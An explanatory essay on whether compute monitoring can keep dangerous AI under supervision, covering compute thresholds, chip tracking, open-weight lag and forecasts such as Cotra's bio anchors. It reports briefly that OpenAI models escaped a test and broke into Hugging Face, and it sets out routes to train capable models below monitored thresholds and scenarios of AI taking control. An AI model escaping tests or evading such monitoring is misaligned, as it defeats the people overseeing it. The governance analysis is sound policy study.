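# How Much Computing Power Dangerous AI Needs, and How Long Monitoring It Can Work

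## Compute, monitoring and the argument that links them

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to modern artificial intelligence. Developers train a large AI model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories, so researchers and some governments hope to supervise the development of dangerous AI by tracking them. This can work only if training a dangerous system takes more computation than anyone could use unnoticed. But as methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same level of ability. If someone will eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on unmonitored hardware, when will that be possible, and why do informed estimates differ so much?

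### Counting compute

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs these steps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which corresponds to the length of the whole journey. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and call each factor of ten an order of magnitude. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is one order of magnitude larger than a run of 10^24 and three larger than a run of 10^22.

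The total computation used in a training run is the product of four numbers: how many chips there are, how fast each one is, what share of that speed goes into useful work (the utilisation), and how long they run. Utilisation is always below one because chips spend time waiting for data from each other. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Suppose that each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second at full speed, that utilisation is 40 per cent, and that the machine trains one model for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The speed and utilisation are round assumptions, not measurements of that machine.

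20,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

On the same assumptions, the machine passes 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and 10^26 after a little under five months. Two hundred such chips would need four years to reach 10^25, and a single chip would need about 800 years. The usual unit for measuring a mixed stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would match the stock's capacity.

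There is no agreed standard for what to include in the total, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long main run on general data. They leave out test runs and post-training, which is any training after the main run, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. A developer who uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the main run and 4 × 10^24 for everything else exceeds 10^25 only under the broader count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that newer techniques make it even harder to decide what to count, since models increasingly learn from the output of other models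 or from playing against themselves. The choice matters a great deal for a company close to a legal threshold, but less for an argument in which the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Why supervisors would watch chips

The three technical inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are a good place to intervene because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and their supply chain is concentrated.

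AI supercomputers are detectable because they are large. One with tens of thousands of chips sits in a data centre that can cover several football fields, cost several billion dollars and require permits and a power allocation. The 20,000-chip machine would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting its cooling and networking. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. But detection quickly becomes harder as the hardware shrinks. By the same arithmetic, 200 chips draw about a quarter of a megawatt, roughly as much as a few hundred American households. An owner could also put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and satellite images don't show what its computers are doing.

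Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, in the last resort by unplugging it, which can't be done to an algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the more advanced classes of chip in 2020, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for the design of data-centre graphics processors (GPUs, such as the H100). Those shares are some years old, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, still finds that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. A supervisor tracking new chips therefore has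 few places to start from, which makes new production considerably easier to follow than the chips already sold.

Supervisors have more reason to watch training than inference, the running of finished models, because an unwilling developer has far more hardware to hide during training, and because training comes before there is anything to steal or copy. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that training a leading model may take something like 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single copy of the finished model runs on only a few. A finished model is also a file. The largest freely downloadable ones take up about a terabyte, and Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

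### What monitoring consists of

The proposals combine several measures, the first of which is tracking AI chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, and Barnett would add mechanisms on the chips that report their location. The second measure is to require cloud providers and AI developers to report large clusters (groups of chips that work as a single system) and how much compute they use for training.

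The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers checks the notification before granting access. Supervisors could also monitor the work the chips are doing, using hardware that attests to some property of a computation without revealing the developer's secrets. It is very uncertain how soon such hardware could be used between rival states. The expert views reported in the UN brief range from two years and some tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

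These measures depend on one another. A duty to declare training runs catches only developers who obey it or who rent compute from somebody who does. To find an undeclared run, a supervisor has to know where the chips are, so the strictest proposals start with the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. In Barnett's summary of that regime, states would move all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres, send new chips only there, and restrict research that makes training cheaper.

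### The thresholds in force

Existing laws are much more modest. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The United States set the first in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office.

Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and could therefore pose a systemic risk. As Erben and colleagues explain, the provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act also provides for updating the threshold as technology develops. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation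 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the law's most significant change as the postponement of obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. Those obligations are in a different part of the Act from the threshold.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than that. They must publish a transparency report for each such model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These larger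 developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The count of operations includes later fine-tuning, and the threshold was still 10^26 in September 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter, after its own models had escaped a test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices California faces in putting the policy into practice. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American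 Enterprise Institute 2026) groups with California's as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European and Californian thresholds place duties on developers, who know what they are training and are supposed to disclose it. Neither threshold forbids training a large model or marks the size at which a secret run would be detected. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to use the threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, rather than to follow a fixed level of capability over time. A threshold of that kind can rise as the industry grows. Keeping everyone from reaching a particular dangerous capability is harder, because the compute it takes falls while the industry's budgets rise.

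### The argument

The case for expecting monitoring to stop working at some point has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training a dangerous AI system takes at least a certain amount of compute, R.
2. R falls every year, at some rate, because methods improve.
3. Under a given monitoring regime, training runs smaller than a certain amount, F, go unnoticed.
4. So monitoring under that regime fails when R has fallen to F.

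The compute requirement, R, is the least training compute a developer needs to reach a given dangerous capability with the methods available at a given date. R is meaningless unless both are specified. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. The unmonitored budget, F, is the largest amount of training compute an actor could use without anyone noticing. F depends on the monitoring regime. A government that inspects every cluster of a few dozen chips leaves a smaller F than one that reads satellite images of data centres. F can also grow under an unchanged regime, for instance if smugglers accumulate more chips.

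The margin is the distance between R and F in orders of magnitude, or log10 R minus log10 F. If R were 10^27 FLOP and F were 10^24 (both invented for the example), the margin would be three. The crossing date is the day the margin reaches zero. How long the margin lasts depends on its size and on how fast R and F change.

Monitoring "fails" on the crossing date in the sense that an actor with the right methods and the full unmonitored budget could then train the dangerous system without the supervisors noticing. This does not imply that anyone has those methods or wants to use them. The supervisors could lower F by tightening the regime, but they would have to inspect smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett puts the limit of this approach at the point where a single consumer GPU would be enough to train the system.

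Barnett states much the same argument the other way round, as two conditions for a training threshold to be effective. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Neither version shows how long monitoring will work, because each premise depends on a number that nobody knows well. On the first, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". On the second, Barnett cites estimates that the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Direct comparisons of older and newer models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but they use so little data that the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

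The spread in the second number alone explains much of why informed people disagree about the date. If R falls by a factor of 3 a year, it takes about two years to fall tenfold; at a factor of 60, it takes less than seven months. The third number is no more certain, because nobody knows how much would be too much, as Barnett says of the spread of hardware. He doubts that the crossing would be visible in advance, and thinks governments may learn of such a point only after they have passed it.

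## What "the compute needed for dangerous AI" refers to

"Dangerous AI" can refer to several capabilities, each with its own R. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) warns of four kinds of catastrophe: loss of human control over AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and a lasting authoritarian order. War and authoritarian lock-in probably depend on how far one state is ahead of its rivals, so they are hard to tie to a fixed amount of compute. Misuse and loss of control depend more on what a system can do, most importantly whether it can help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyber attacks without human direction, automate AI research, or take control from humans.

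Models may not gain these capabilities at the same time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures chemistry and biology, cyber skills and autonomy separately. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first reached its expert baseline for open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and first completed expert-level cyber tasks in 2025. A single FLOP threshold would not have reflected that difference, though models have improved a good deal since. Making a weapon also takes more than answers to a biologist's questions, so even within biology R depends on whom the model helps and what that person could do alone.

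Cyber attack is the easiest of the four to test, because testers can build a network and let a model attack it. Automated research is harder to test because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows how to measure whether a system could by itself set off the development of a catastrophically dangerous one. There is no example of AI taking control from humans to measure, so any estimate of R for that has to be indirect.

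Automated research also lowers the compute needed for the other three dangers, because it produces better methods. Barnett notes that a model able to do such research could make this progress through inference alone, without another large training run for a supervisor to find.

### A definition that includes the precursors

Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four criteria:

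- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that does;
- somebody could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- somebody could modify it so that it helps to develop a harmful system.

He draws the line this widely because a government that permits any of these systems may lose the option of restraining AI later. The wide line also changes R. If any one criterion is enough, the compute requirement for the whole definition is the smallest of the four separate requirements:

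R(dangerous) = min[R(direct harm), R(helps to build), R(modifiable to harm), R(modifiable to help build)]

Adding a criterion can lower R but never raise it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system able to cause a catastrophe takes 10^28 FLOP, that one able to automate enough AI research takes 10^27, and that a general model takes 10^26 before further training enables it to automate that research. The first criterion alone gives an R of 10^28, and all four together give 10^26. With an unmonitored budget of 10^24, the wider definition shrinks the margin from four orders of magnitude to two. If R falls by a factor of 60 a year, this makes the crossing date a little over one year earlier. If R falls by a factor of 3 a year, the date is about four years earlier, so two people who agree on every fact about the technology could still give dates four years apart because they use different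 definitions.

The definition sets no limit on modification, but it needs one, because with enough further training a developer could turn even a harmless model into a dangerous one. For monitoring, a natural limit is F, so a modification counts if somebody could carry it out unnoticed. The word "substantially" also leaves room for judgement, because AI companies are already trying to automate their own research. Barnett treats the systems of 2026 as not catastrophically dangerous and would let people go on using them, but someone who reads "substantially" more strictly might not.

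### Starting from somebody else's model

Training a model from scratch takes more compute than building on an existing one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models already in use, summarises earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. Developers could fine-tune an existing model, reuse parts of one, expand a small model into a larger one, or run a model for much longer than usual.

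Further training is the most straightforward of these. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and build on the computation already used to train it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That would take two hundred H100s more than two years, whereas downloading the weights takes hours.

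A recent case shows how much a model can gain from training after the main run. In August 2026 another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, which it considered so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that "every gain comes from post-training". The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so in principle anyone with Z.ai's methods, data and post-training compute could have made the same improvements without repeating the main run. That compute may have been substantial, since Z.ai says it scaled up post-training.

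Distillation means training a model on the output of a stronger one. The developer needs enough of the stronger model's answers but not its weights, so distillation can also work with a closed model whose owner sells access. Generating the answers and training the new model both take compute, but the stronger model's own training doesn't have to be repeated. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) lists distillation and fine-tuning among the methods that can improve a model without necessarily requiring a matching increase in compute. Cohere develops AI models and has an interest in where governments set compute thresholds, though the technical point is not controversial. It is less clear how much of a particular dangerous capability would transfer to the new model.

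The remaining route needs no training. A model can often do more if it works on a problem for longer, tries it repeatedly or uses external tools. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates models by the length of the hacking tasks they complete half the time, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 3.1 hours. When the testers reran its failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), its score rose to 10.5 hours. Some of the gain may come just from having another try. Ansari suggests that extra inference might reduce a requirement of 10^26 training FLOP to 10^24, but these figures are illustrative, not measured.

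These routes change what a supervisor should compare with F. If an actor has to train a model from scratch, it is R. Once a suitable open-weight model exists, it is only the compute the actor still has to add, which is zero if the released model is already dangerous. R for training from scratch could still be 10^27 on the day of the release, but actors would no longer need that much compute. A release can therefore immediately remove a margin that better methods would take years to wear down.

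### Why nobody can take a model back

Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them, because people can share their copies and run them on private machines. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out that users who host an open-weight model themselves can also circumvent its safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist attempts to persuade the model to ignore them.

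Keeping a model private helps with the public but not necessarily with rival governments. Suppose a developer trains a dangerous model, regrets it and deletes it. Proving the deletion to another state is difficult because, as Barnett explains, training already involves many copies of the weights on different chips, and developers save more copies along the way. Tamper-proof logs of the training run would not be enough, because someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical side effects of the hardware's operation. The developer has the easiest access to that hardware and may be the party whose promise is in doubt. Inspectors who arrive after training also cannot rule out that someone had already taken a copy elsewhere.

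Supervisors would then have to monitor inference. Barnett says they could either detect forbidden work, such as weapons development, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either method would have to cover every small cluster able to run the dangerous model, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Ansari's survey offers some support for that view. Of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference, fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none is rated adequate against a capable state running the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), and they cover commercial providers, not people running models on their own computers.

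### How far open-weight models trail

This matters mainly because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average gap at four months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

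"Not significantly better" is a lenient test, because the open-weight model only had to outscore the older leader in 5 per cent of the comparisons that Epoch AI made by resampling the test results. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Four months therefore looks like the low end.

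Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open-weight models in a degraded form.

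AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares models on cyber attack more directly. It puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave the models 70 tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the tasks are at expert level.

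AISI also tested the models on simulated networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has few such networks. The networks also lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

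AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in cyber skill it had seen in April, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out a month after the warning. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports a test by Anthropic in which the models tried to exploit flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, so the gap on that benchmark had nearly closed within about four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag on a broader cyber index, where GLM-5.3 performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

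Some of the disagreement comes from when people measure the lag between open-weight and closed models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures it on the day each open-weight model is released and finds lags of roughly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026. The newest model in his count, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model was available by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the days between releases, so it tends to get a larger number.

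This evidence doesn't show how far open-weight models trail in biology or AI research, and AISI states that its cyber results support no inferences about other capabilities. The lag varies with the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. The organisations releasing these models train them on large clusters that a supervisor could find, so a ban on releasing dangerous models might lengthen the lag considerably. Without such a ban, the cost of training a model from scratch would keep people from a capability for perhaps half a year after the first closed model had it.

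### Two hard cases

A small model trained only on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, doesn't fit well into a definition built around general AI. President Biden's executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models using such data, a thousandth of the 10^26 for general models. Two hundred H100s can perform 10^23 operations in about two weeks. The threshold is a legal choice, not evidence that a model of that size is dangerous. But if such a model did give decisive help with a weapon, monitoring large clusters would not catch its training.

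Whether such a model is "catastrophically dangerous" in Barnett's sense depends on whether "direct" covers harm done through a human user, since the model designs a molecule but a person has to make it. If it does, one capable biology model could lower the R of the entire definition to 10^23 or below, even though the R for automating research or taking control would be unchanged. If it doesn't, the definition leaves out one of the best-known dangers. It is better to give biology models their own R and to ask separately whether monitoring compute can reduce the danger they pose. Barnett's own regime might permit them, since it could allow training runs that are small or that aim at narrow, safe domains, and counting operations can confirm that a run is small but not that it is safe.

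The other awkward case is a general model that seems harmless at release and becomes dangerous only when somebody runs it for a very long time. By Barnett's first criterion it was dangerous all along, since it could cause the harm, but testers with a smaller budget could not have known. Any statement of R therefore has to specify how much inference the user can run, and R falls as that amount rises.

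Whether a supervisor could notice this inference depends on the danger. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, it needs about 44 billion operations per token, or 4.4 × 10^18 for a run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's simulated attacks. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a million times as many. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, one such run would take a single H100 about three hours, and even if the real figure is ten times higher, no monitoring regime would detect it. AISI put the price of a run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. More tokens do not always help, though. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled.

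Automating AI research might take far more compute. On the same assumptions, 10,000 copies of the same model, each processing 100 million tokens a day, would need about 1,300 H100s running continuously. Barnett argues that if dangerous inference takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that supervisors already watch. Compute monitoring might therefore restrain a research effort of that size, even though it could not stop a single cyber attack that used the same downloaded model.

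## Estimates of how much compute dangerous AI needs

Once somebody has trained a model with a dangerous capability, the compute that went into the model is an upper bound on R for that capability. The bound also holds at every later date, since published methods stay available. The true R may be much lower, because a company that reaches a capability first is usually building the best general model it can afford and has no reason to look for the smallest training run that would have been enough.

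Only forecasts exist for how much compute is needed to create dangers that no existing model poses. The best-known forecasts date from 2020 to 2023, and their central figures range from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

### Models that already exist

In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber attack in the company's safety framework. If OpenAI is right, R for that kind of attack is at most Astra's training compute. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so nobody outside the company can put a number on the bound. Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of Claude Opus 5.5 either, so outsiders can't derive a number from its assessment of that model's usefulness for chemical and biological weapons.

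For those weapons, it is also uncertain whether the models have the capability. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models substantially help novices develop such weapons. This doesn't show that the models do provide such help, so a classification made as a precaution gives no upper bound on R, even if the training compute is known.

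Public training compute figures are easier to find for older models, and most of those for newer models cover open-weight releases. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, Google's PaLM about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, and the largest run of 2023 about 10^25. MIRI estimates about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and describes both as near the frontier. These two estimates bound R only for the capabilities those models have, which MIRI considers insufficient to cause a catastrophe.

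Biology models take less compute to train, but still a substantial amount. EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for ESM3, a model of proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute and its partners, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of genetic code. The usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Two hundred H100s could do either run in less than a year. Both runs used more than ten times the 10^23 reporting threshold in President Biden's order, but neither model is known to give decisive help with a weapon, and Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. These figures show how much compute a strong biology model takes, but R for a biological weapon could be higher or lower.

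Existing models don't give an equally firm lower bound. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP turns out to be harmless, that shows only that one developer's way of using that much compute did not produce a dangerous system. Another developer with better data might have produced one with less. MIRI says "nobody knows" how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notably dangerous system. Its proposed treaty would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI calls this limit a gamble that 10^24 is too little for superintelligence with the methods in use when the treaty begins.

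### Counting the brain's operations

Forecasters have long used the human brain as a guide because it is the only known system with general intelligence. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, based on the number of operations the brain performs per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

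The brain's computing speed is hard to estimate. Joseph Carlsmith studied the question in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much early work on AI risk. One of his methods starts from the synapses, the connections between brain cells. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and each passes on a signal about once a second or less. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, reproducing all of them takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities. A single H100 runs at about that speed.

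This figure is for running a mind, whereas R concerns training one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to use estimates of the first kind to work out how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, if researchers had a few years to experiment. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that "transformative" means many copies of the model would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. A model could be a serious danger in cyber attack or biology long before it met this demanding standard, so Cotra's figures are most relevant to automated research and loss of control.

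Cotra had no single way to decide what "training the brain" should mean, so she used six, which she called anchors. Two of them count operations directly. The lifetime anchor takes a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for the billion seconds (32 years) that a person needs to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra then raised this about a thousandfold, because machines learn less efficiently than people, and once more for reasons explained below. The evolution anchor instead counts the work of every nervous system since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with roughly the brain of a nematode worm at 10^4 FLOP per second, over 10^16 seconds:

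10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The other four anchors assume a model that runs at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Cotra's figure for the brain, and ask how much experience it would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of separate pieces of experience that a model of that size needs, where α is about 0.8. H, the effective horizon, is the length of one such piece, meaning how much experience the model must go through before one can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon is about one word for grammar, but may be years for a skill such as learning a new profession.

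Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, H, so she split the brain-sized network into three anchors with short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor also has a long horizon, but its parameter count is the number of bytes in the human genome, 750 million, instead of the brain-sized network's 3 × 10^14 or so.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Spread assumed | Weight |
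|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain, birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude, longer tail upwards | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 3 orders from the horizon alone | 20% |
| Genome | genome-sized network, feedback within 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 3 orders either way in the number of parameters | 10% |
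| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 3 orders from the horizon alone | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 3 orders from the horizon alone | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | standard deviation of about 5 orders, longer tail downwards | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The cumulative weight, counted from the top of the table, reaches 50 per cent within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the distribution is near 10^35 FLOP.

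Cotra said that the weights are her own judgement. She doubted the lifetime anchor partly because no company had yet trained a transformative model. The most expensive training run she knew of, DeepMind's AlphaStar, took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if a few times more had been enough for a transformative model, some company would surely have paid for it. She therefore ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to everything up to 10^27, which removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28.

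The top of the range is no more reliable. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues against treating 10^41 as a ceiling, because the count covers the animals' brains but not their environment. Repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating an environment too, which could take far more compute than feeding text to a language model.

### What became of the anchors

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. Cotra's 2020 report had implied about 8 per cent by 2030 and 47 per cent by 2050. She raised her estimates because a less capable system might be transformative, training with short horizons might be enough, and the field had moved surprisingly fast. The first two are reasons to lower R itself, because the short-horizon anchor's median is more than three orders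 of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor's.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, attributes the late dates mostly to another input, the rate at which methods improve. Cotra had assumed about 30 per cent a year, but later measurements put the rate nearer 200 per cent, a tripling each year. She had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other part of the model, and had taken the rate mainly from one study of image recognition. According to the retrospective, her approach with the corrected rate gives dates close to those that forecasters now favour.

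The retrospective also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and we still don't have human-level AI. This seems to confuse two meanings of "horizon". Cotra's H is the delay before feedback in training, whereas the retrospective's evidence, from the testing organisation METR, concerns the length of the tasks a finished model can complete. A model that learns mostly by predicting the next word gets its feedback almost immediately. If it can still do work that takes a person hours, short-horizon training can produce models that handle long tasks, and R is probably in the lower part of Cotra's range.

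### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published an estimate, which it calls the Direct Approach, that doesn't use the brain at all. It starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts how well a language model will do from its size and its data:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing isn't fully predictable. The rest of the loss measures how far the model's text still differs from human text.

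Epoch AI interprets that remainder through a test in which a judge reads a scientific paper and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The larger the remainder, the more evidence each token gives the judge. If the remainder is so small that the judge could read a whole paper and still not know, the model can write papers that pass for a scientist's, and Epoch AI takes this as a good sign that it could do the science. Epoch AI starts with the length of the text, calculates the loss the model would need to pass the test, and then estimates the least training compute that would reach that loss.

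Epoch AI used probability distributions for every input. A single calculation with values from the middle of them looks like this:

1. A human judge needs about 20,000 tokens to tell the model from an expert. Epoch AI's range runs from 2,000 to 222,000, and a typical scientific paper has about 5,600.
2. Epoch AI's median guess is that a perfect judge would need 53 times fewer, so about 400.
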